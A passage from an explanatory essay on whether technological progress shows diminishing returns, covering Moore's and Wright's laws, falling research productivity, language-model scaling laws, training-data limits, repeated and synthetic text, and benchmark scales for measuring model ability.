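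Moore's law and Wright's law can fit the same data. Researchers have generalized Moore's law into the claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whereas Wright's law relates cost to cumulative output. The researcher Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws predict the same costs if cumulative output grows exponentially.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and sources of energy. They had 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each technology. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A later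 test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law led to a large error, the other usually did too.

Nagy and colleagues found that costs in beer production and offshore gas pipelines followed the same general pattern as in computers, but fell more slowly. Their data probably overstate progress across technology as a whole, because they needed at least ten unbroken years of figures for each product, and products that failed early seldom leave such a record. Their forecasts also became very uncertain over long periods. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of expected error from 0.4 to 11 cents.

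The data don't show whether production itself lowers costs. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling even if a factory stopped expanding, while Wright's law implies that the fall would slow. To separate the two, researchers would need many technologies whose output shrank or stopped growing, and the 62 cases include very few.

Cost and top performance can also follow different curves in the same product. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) reports that the price of the Ford Model T followed Wright's law quite well. Cars became much cheaper to make while each extra mile per hour of top speed became more expensive.

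### The growing research effort behind Moore's law

A technology can improve at a steady rate because more and more people work on it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much this had happened. They treated a technology's growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain a fixed percentage growth rate, but if productivity falls, sustaining that rate takes more researchers.

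They calculated their "effective number" of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the wage of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Unlike a head count, it includes spending on equipment. It should also correct for differences in talent, as long as wages reflect those differences.

Moore's law is the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip rose by a steady rate of about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers grew more than 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its starting level. The transistor count doubled 21 or 22 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

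A rough calculation shows how much the extra researchers mattered. If the difficulty of each doubling depends only on how many doublings came before it, a workforce that stayed at its 1971 size would have managed about ten doublings by 2014. Chips would then have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971. The actual increase was more than a millionfold. To double the transistor count that chips actually reached in 2014, a workforce of the 1971 size would have needed about 36 years.

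Chip factories also became more expensive. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building one doubles about every four years. If both Rock's law and Moore's law held for 40 years, a chip would have about a million times as many transistors, and a factory would cost about a thousand times as much.

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in crop yields, medicine and data on individual companies too. They calculated that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review from What's New Under the Sun, broadly agrees, describing rising research effort per improvement in varied fields. So does a review on the blog Nintil, which points to a follow-up study that applied the method outside the United States.

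The figures depend heavily on which research is counted. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put the increase in research effort for Moore's law at more than 75 times in an early draft of the paper. The published version also includes a narrower estimate of about 8 times, which leaves out much of the chip companies' research on other products.

The most thorough criticism concerns the unit of measurement. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that the result assumes each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. They also object that the economists changed units between cases, measuring percentage growth for chips and crops but years of life gained for medicine.

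In a reply printed with the essay, the four economists grant that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because rising living standards depend on it, and they claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They argue that the medical case supports this, since even linear progress there took a growing research effort.

Guzey and colleagues also show that a few further assumptions could eliminate the increase in effort per doubling for Moore's law. For example, talented engineers may have left for software companies, and aging firms such as Intel may have become less efficient. In that case, the researchers or their employers would have got worse, while ideas stayed as easy to find. But the critics think it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling stayed constant. Their objections are a good reason to distrust the number 18, but a weaker reason to doubt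 that effort rose.

The figures for the whole economy are less secure because they rest on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. By this measure, US productivity fell slightly between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose 38-fold. Case studies of single products have the opposite weakness, because they leave out new fields. Nicholas Bloom said in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen that individual fields obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear to offset this. The same question applies on a smaller scale to Foster's successor technologies.

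Research productivity can therefore fall while progress stays steady, and heavy investment may even cause the fall. In their 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in semiconductors because companies expanded their research so quickly. More researchers use up the available improvements sooner. An industry with a stagnant research budget might show a smaller fall in productivity but much less progress. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same paper, likewise argues that ideas can become harder to find without progress stagnating.

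### What decides which pattern a technology follows

Premise 1 therefore holds well beyond cars, but it doesn't determine the pace of future progress, which depends partly on the exponent. Under Wright's law, halving the cost requires cumulative output to double if the exponent α is 1, to grow about ninefold if α is 0.32, and to grow about a millionfold if α is 0.05. All three curves are power laws with diminishing returns, but few companies could keep paying for progress along the third for long.

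How far a technology is from its limit also matters, and past performance alone is a poor guide to that distance. Forecasters need separate evidence, such as the law of physics that caps a motor's efficiency. Without it, they may not be able to tell whether a plateau comes from the limit, a bottleneck in one part, or, as in Christensen's disk drives, a decision to stop trying.

When a technology isn't near a limit, its progress depends largely on how long its inputs can keep growing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, faster than most rich economies grow. A small industry can keep this up for decades, but as it takes a larger share of the world's money, engineers or electricity, its inputs can't keep growing faster than the economy that supplies them.

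A successor method can make up for a poor exponent or a nearby limit, but it is the hardest of these factors to forecast because it may come from another field. In 1963, a forecaster who had studied only wheel-driven record cars would have had little reason to expect the speed record to rise another 200 mph by the end of 1965. The gain came from jet engines developed for aircraft.

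## What more compute and data buy in prediction accuracy

Premise 2 of Diallo's argument is that language models face diminishing returns in compute and data. This premise is easiest to test on loss, the average prediction error that pretraining reduces, because researchers have fitted formulas to loss over a very wide range of compute. The formulas all support the premise, but they seem to differ on how quickly returns diminish. Halving the loss takes a million times as much compute under one formula and 50 to 90 times as much under another.

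### The power law of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), the amount of text (0.095) and compute (0.050), as long as the other inputs weren't limiting performance. At a given size, deep, narrow networks and shallow, wide ones had similar loss.

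With an exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers loss by 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰, times the compute, which is about a million. Toby Ord highlights this figure in an essay for Forethought. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy desired. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the computation it requires grows as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

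Developers were impressed anyway. Ord thinks they had reason to be, because in 2020 a company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were large enough to justify the cost.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves, but they knew one had to come because loss can't fall to zero. They also found that two of their laws would contradict each other at a loss of about 1.7 and roughly 10²⁴ FLOP of compute, though the compute figure was uncertain by a factor of ten either way. They guessed that 1.7 might be close to the irreducible loss, which no model could remove. GPT-4 later used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Ord.

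### A formula with a floor

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. They trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind, then called DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data.

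Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make the prediction and four to adjust the weights, so compute is C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed C has to choose between a larger model and more text. Substituting D = C/(6N) gives a loss that depends only on N:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(C/6)^(−β)·N^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third, since less compute is left for text. The loss is lowest where the two effects balance, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. At the best split, the two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as compute grows. Combining this condition with C ≈ 6ND, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either one back into its own term gives

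L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

So the reducible loss is a power law in compute, with exponent αβ/(α+β). If α and β were both one third, the exponent would be one sixth, and halving the reducible loss would take 2⁶ = 64 times the compute.

The fitted values are close to one third, but researchers have disputed them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colors of a published chart and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fit was wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. It implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new fit gives about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and the model it built. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to DeepMind's results on another collection of web text and assumed that α and β were equal.

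| Fit | α | β | Irreducible loss E | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 | 0.176 | 51 times |

The last two rows agree well, but all three use training runs from one laboratory. The standard errors in the re-fit are about 0.02 for each exponent. If both exponents were off by that much in the same direction, a halving would take anywhere from 40 to 60 times as much compute.

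Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then used these constants to predict the loss at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the most and least optimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of this spread comes from careless fitting, but some would remain with perfect fitting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that DeepMind's formula fits its own data well, but that its predictions for larger models get worse the further it extrapolates.

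The advice on how to split compute between model size and training text has held up better. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step and normally shrinks during training. The earlier experiments had used the same schedule for shrinking it in every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

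DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters but was trained on about a fifth of the text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice still holds when there are sizable errors in the underlying numbers.

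### Why one answer is a million and the other about fifty

Ord's million is how many times more compute it takes to halve the whole loss on a curve with no floor. The figure of 50 to 90 is the multiple needed to halve only the part above the floor, which is small in a large model. With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible and 0.16 reducible (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The next table starts from Chinchilla and compares the re-fitted curve with a loss that keeps falling at the 2020 exponent of 0.050.

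| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Reducible loss, re-fitted curve | Total loss, re-fitted curve | Total loss, exponent 0.050 and no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 | 1.83 | 0.99 |

On the re-fitted curve, no amount of compute halves the total loss. A million times Chinchilla's compute would lower it by only 7 percent, while removing over 90 percent of what can be removed. (OpenAI's figures of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 lie below this floor because the company measured them on different text.)

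The two curves nearly match over the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied. On the re-fitted curve, total loss falls with a local exponent of about 0.05 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but only 0.014 at the 6 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla. Over a short range, a curve that flattens towards a floor can look like a power law with no floor, much as the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

Ord had noticed that the curve in DeepMind's own chart of loss against compute flattens instead of following a straight line. He thought this made the outlook worse, because each further improvement takes more compute than the 2020 law predicted. This is correct for total loss, but it should count against the models only if total loss is the right thing to measure.

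Kaplan and colleagues gave a good argument that it isn't. Suppose someone adds a string of random tokens to every passage in the test. Nobody can predict random tokens, so every model's loss goes up by the same amount, though no model has become worse. Halving the total loss is now harder or even impossible, but the distance from the floor hasn't changed. They suggested that even a small reduction in this distance might be a large improvement in quality. But nobody can observe the floor directly, and estimates of how much is left to gain differ widely. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.23 under the first fit in the table of constants and 0.16 under the second.

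By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. If all three had used the same training methods, each step would have removed roughly half of the reducible loss. Users noticed a clear improvement both times, so halving the reducible loss seems to be useful, but with unchanged methods it takes about 70 times as much compute. Lu (2026) points out in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* that compute in these scaling laws is an abstract count of operations, which more efficient hardware and software can make much cheaper to carry out.

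The exponents for cars and language models aren't directly comparable, although cars look far easier to improve because eight times the power doubles their top speed. Doubling a car's speed halves the time it takes to cover a given distance, but halving a model's reducible loss doesn't make it twice as good in any obvious sense. The exponent also depends on the choice of measure. A car's top speed grows as the cube root of power, but its kinetic energy at top speed grows as power to the two thirds. For a language model, the reciprocal of total loss gives Ord's exponent of one twentieth, and the reciprocal of reducible loss gives about one sixth. If each halving of the reducible loss counts as one equal step, the same data show logarithmic returns.

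The pace of progress also depends on how fast the inputs grow, and they have grown much faster for AI than for cars. The power of record cars tripled between the Bugatti Veyron of 2005 and the Yangwang U9 Xtreme of 2025. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

### Why the exponents are small

The cube in the car's formula comes from mechanics. Nobody has derived the exponents for language models with the same certainty, but several theories attribute them to the statistical distribution of language.

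*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a model learns separate skills and facts, called quanta. Some are useful in almost every sentence and others very rarely. The theory assumes that a model learns the most frequently needed quanta first, and that the frequency of the *k*-th most frequently needed is proportional to k^−(a+1), where *a* is a positive constant. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes errors wherever it needs one of the others. Adding up the frequencies of the missing quanta gives a reducible loss proportional to n^−a.

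If *a* = 0.5, a value chosen for simple arithmetic, the model must learn four times as many skills to halve the reducible loss. If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, the model has to be four times larger. The rarest new skill appears only an eighth as often as the rarest old one (4^1.5 = 8), so it takes eight times the text to provide enough examples of it. Training a model four times larger on eight times the text takes 32 times the compute. Returns diminish because the skills left to learn are increasingly rare.

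As the theory predicts, small networks trained on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of different frequencies learned each subtask rather suddenly, while their average error over all the subtasks fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models was weaker. The loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually over several sizes, perhaps because predicting them takes several skills at once.

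The theory also predicts that the exponent for data should equal a/(a+1), where *a* is the exponent for parameters. With the re-fitted 0.348 for parameters, that gives 0.26, well below the fitted 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly argues that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training length.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on how much of the preceding text a model can use. Earlier words help predict the next one, but the connection between two words weakens with distance. In a small collection of text, coincidences hide the weak connections between distant words. More text reduces this noise, so the model can use words from further back.

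The theory uses two measurements of the text and no fitted constants. The first is how fast uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as the visible context grows. With *n* tokens of context, the gap shrinks as n^−p. The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades as they get further apart. At a distance of *n* tokens, it falls as n^−q. Noise falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of text. The distance over which correlations can be distinguished from noise therefore grows as the amount of text to the power 1/(2q), and the reducible loss falls with exponent p/(2q). The predicted exponent is 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agree with the losses of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on those texts. At these rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 40 times as much text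 for the stories and about 140 times as much for Wikipedia.

If this explanation is right, the exponent depends more on the language than on the model, and a family of network designs will share it. A better design could then lower the curve without making it steeper. But the evidence covers only small models that predict from the previous few dozen tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open the possibility that another kind of network would learn with a larger exponent. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also connects scaling to language, deriving the power law in several steps from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words in any text are very common and most are rare.

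### Whether developers are running out of text

Diallo says that developers have already collected the public text that people have written. In the formula, a fixed supply of text fixes the term B/D^β. With 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, that term is 0.032 under the re-fitted constants. A larger model could not bring the loss closer to the floor than that, at least with one pass through the text. A limit on data therefore does limit how far the loss can fall, but Chinchilla's reducible loss could still fall by four fifths before reaching that limit.

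*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. If developers split that compute between model size and training text in the recommended way, they need about twice as much text each year. After ten years they would need roughly a thousand times as much, but the amount of text on the web would have grown by only about a third.

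The shortage may not limit the best models yet. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of 10²⁶ FLOP is to train a model with about 0.9 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens of text. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that, so by this rule they needed little more text than Meta had used two years earlier. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 180 trillion tokens.

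Many developers train on much more text than the rule suggests, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the smallest Llama 3 model at nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Text runs short sooner for such models, but developers can ease the shortage by making the model larger.

An important difference between training text and fuel is that a developer can use the same text again.

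### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. To measure this more closely, Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as each run that repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens.

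The value of repeated tokens falls after that. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, they were worth on average half as much as fresh ones by the fourth or fifth epoch. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. If the first epoch counts in full and each repeat counts half, five epochs are equivalent to about three times the original text, and ten epochs to about 5.5 times.

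Repeating the training text too many times makes the model memorize it and get worse at predicting anything else, a problem known as overfitting. In about a quarter of the comparisons Chai and Xiong could make, repeated training ended with a higher loss than a single pass, or epoch, over the same text. The penalty grew almost in proportion to the number of extra epochs and to the number of parameters per unique token. For a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

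In experiments for *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found that a shortage of text raises loss more for larger models. This is a problem for developers who hope to make up for scarce text with larger models. DeepMind's formula implies instead that the shortage raises every model's loss by the same amount, because it adds separate terms for size and data.

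Better training methods can recover some of this shortfall. Kim and colleagues limited the training data to 200 million tokens and asked how far unlimited compute could lower the loss. With the usual settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. They then raised weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value. This setting keeps the weights small, which discourages memorization. With the higher weight decay, loss fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

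Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.27, and making those models larger lowered it further. The usual method, which already repeated its text, would have needed about five times as much text to do as well. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain, equal to having 1.3 times as much text, by also training their models on copies of the text with random words hidden.

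These experiments are tiny compared with commercial training: Llama 3 trained on 75,000 times as much text as Kim and colleagues allowed themselves. Kim and colleagues predict from their fitted curves that the gain will persist with more text, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) offers theoretical arguments and some experiments suggesting that large datasets tolerate more repetition than small ones. Even so, a fivefold gain would offset less than two and a half years of growth if the demand for text doubled every year. Developers would then have to keep finding such gains or accept slower returns from compute.

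### Training on text that models write

Models can also produce any amount of new text, which Diallo compares to a car siphoning its own exhaust. The concern is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output may get worse with each generation. Suppose that a fact appears in one of every million documents. A perfect imitator of human writing that produces a million documents has a 37 percent chance of leaving the fact out. If that happens, a model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can any later model in the chain. If Michaud and colleagues are right that further progress consists of learning ever rarer skills, this copying would remove the material most useful for training a larger model.

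The calculation assumes that the synthetic text replaces the human text. A developer who adds synthetic documents but keeps the original ones also keeps the rare facts. Kim and colleagues found that model output can help when human text is scarce. They trained a single model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83 percent of the group's advantage. They also trained a model to imitate another of the same size and design, and it reached a lower loss than the model it imitated. It had no new facts to learn from, so the gain must have come from making better use of the old ones.

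GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories that Cagnetta and colleagues used, so that text is synthetic too. Loss on these stories followed an ordinary power law, so text written by models has some use as training material. But the test measured only how well the new models predicted more stories of the same kind, not whether synthetic text could replace trillions of tokens about everything people write about.

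For some subjects, a developer can add information that the first model lacked by having a computer check its proofs or run its programs and discard the failures. The remaining text is more reliable than the model's unfiltered output. Diallo's exhaust comparison fits unchecked copying much better than this kind of filtering.

### From shrinking gains to converging models

If each reduction in loss costs more than the last, the developers who spend the most might eventually gain little from the extra spending. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses this idea to make the strongest argument from loss curves that competing to build the largest models will stop being worthwhile. It predicts that "meek" models, those trained or run on a small budget, will approach the performance of the best models.

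In the main calculation, two developers each start with a training budget of $1,000, which was enough for a leading model in about 2017. Each year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make each unit of compute 2.8 times as effective. One developer, called "meek", never raises the budget, while the other, the leader, multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both have a reducible loss of 1070·C^(−0.155), with an exponent close to that of DeepMind's original fit. These assumptions give the following figures.

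| Years | Leader's budget | Reducible loss, meek model | Reducible loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 14 | $55 billion | 0.044 | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The gap is widest after a little more than three years. From then on, the leader has so little reducible loss left that even enormous spending can't lower it much, while shared progress keeps lowering the meek model's loss. With the 2020 exponent, the gap would take about ten years to peak but would still close eventually. This result follows from the shape of the curve, provided that the shared improvements continue, and doesn't depend on a shortage of money, chips or text.

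The conclusion depends on measuring the leader's advantage as the difference between the two losses. The ratio between them grows instead. The meek model has 1.8 times the leader's reducible loss after three years, about 7 times after ten, and about 16 times after fourteen. If halving the reducible loss is about as valuable at the end of the curve as at the beginning, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

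Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think that the gap in loss between two models is what counts. One is a calculation of how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5 percent chance of error, which model predicts it better. The amount is inversely proportional to the gap, so it grows as the models converge. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and only about 65, or a few sentences, after fourteen years, though a human reader would need more.

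The model also assumes that every developer gets the same improvements in chips and methods at the same time. A leader that kept its best methods secret would keep its advantage longer. Real prices only partly support the model. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model available with the best one costing between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on a difficult multiple-choice exam had narrowed quickly. When they compared models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but they call those data inconclusive.

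Gundlach and colleagues worry most about their assumption that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text. Predicting that text takes a limited number of abilities, and a small model can eventually learn most of them. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data could teach a model things that human text doesn't contain, and the researchers are uncertain whether their result holds in that case. They also expect the result to be weaker in competition, where one side can look for situations that the other handles badly and a small advantage may decide who wins.

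## From prediction accuracy to ability

Researchers have to choose a scale for measuring a language model's abilities, as they do for measuring how well it predicts text. The choice affects how plausible premise 2 of Diallo's argument looks, because the same improvement can seem tiny on one scale and larger than any earlier one on another.

### Percentage scores

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted the scores of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. Scores jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again to GPT-4, but the new GPT-4 Turbo scored only slightly higher than GPT-4 had 13 months earlier. Marcus saw this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

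Marcus also raised the main objection, which is that a model can't go from 85 to 115 on a test that ends at 100, and the practical limit might be nearer 95. Marcus suspected that the models hadn't reached that limit, and looked for a second test with more room for improvement. On Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle, bright people can probably score over 90 percent, and the models of 2024 scored far below that. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, but two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did only modestly better than GPT-4.

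Because some MMLU questions are faulty, the practical limit on scores is about 93 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, leaving less than seven points to gain, and GPT-4.1 later gained more than half of them. Odds show this progress better than percentages, so the next table divides the points a model earned by the points it missed, counting 25 percent (the score from random guessing) as zero and 93 percent as full marks.

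| Model | MMLU score | Gain in points | Odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4 | | 0.12 | |
| GPT-3 | 43.9 | 11.5 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 42.5 | 9.3 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 23 | 2.5 |

The last step is a third as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 when measured in points, but nearly the same size when measured in odds. If the limit were 100, however, the last step would multiply the odds by only 1.5, so whether progress seems to have slowed can depend on a few faulty questions.

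A harder exam avoids the problem for a while. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4 scored 31 percent, GPT-4o scored 49 percent and GPT-4.5 scored 69 percent. OpenAI released GPT-4o a month after Marcus's post, so scores on at least one test rose sharply around the time MMLU scores had flattened.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated how a larger computing budget would affect the share of AI-written programs that pass their tests.

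| Computing budget | Programs that pass | Programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 65% | 35% |
| $100 million | 75% | 25% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% |
| $1 trillion | 90% | 10% |

The pass rate rises by 10 points for the first tenfold increase in budget, by 5 for the next, and by an average of 3.3 for each of the last three. The failure rate falls by 29 percent, then by 20 percent, then by about 21 percent for each of the last three. From $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase removes about the same share of the remaining failures. Returns per dollar diminish sharply by both measures, but only the pass rate seems to be approaching a limit.

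When CSET published these figures, they were already out of date as forecasts of what models would achieve. Users had found better ways to apply existing models, which had pushed record pass rates above the figures. CSET estimated only what a larger budget would add if nothing else changed.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, made a similar forecast by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy and training compute on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The curve reaches 90 percent at about 10²⁵ FLOP and levels off near 95 percent. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 at 10²⁶, and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. Shukla summarizes the upper part of the curve as one to two points per tenfold increase and concludes that the next generation of models will be "marginally better at drastically higher cost".

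The fit is weak evidence for that conclusion. Shukla anchored the curve to only two models and used an exponent for compute, 0.34, that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for model size. Their exponent for compute is less than half as large. More importantly, any S-shaped curve fitted to percentages has to flatten below 100. Shukla could be right about future MMLU-Pro scores even if models kept improving quickly at everything the exam doesn't test.

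### One scale for many benchmarks

Researchers can get around the 100 percent limit by combining easy and hard benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model *m* a capability C and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

score = σ(α·(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores.

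GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2, they would score 96 and 99.5 percent, a barely visible difference. With a difficulty of 2.5 and the same slope, they would score 14 and 57 percent. The index has no upper limit because a new benchmark can replace one that models have mastered. The scores of models tested on both are used to put the two benchmarks on the same scale.

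The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues could add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or multiply them all by the same factor and divide the slopes by it, without changing any predicted score. They used an old benchmark, WinoGrande, to fix the zero and the unit. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66 percent more than GPT-4's 1.60, but that percentage depends on the choice of zero, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 66 percent more capable. The public version of the index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has a different scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an ECI score of 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a confidence interval from about 152 to 158.

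Differences between capability scores mean more than their ratios. On any one benchmark, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal factors, as in the MMLU table, but this follows from the assumed S-curve. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

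A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Even with these limits, the index is a fairer test of Marcus's claim than MMLU. The best listed model of June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 0.21 units above GPT-4, which was 15 months older. GPT-5, released 14 months later, scored another 0.84 units higher. Marcus had noticed a real slowdown, but it ended soon after his post.

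### Small errors and long tasks

Benchmarks of short questions can also understate progress because much useful work consists of many steps. To fix a bug, for example, a model may have to read dozens of files, find the cause, change the code and run the tests, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result.

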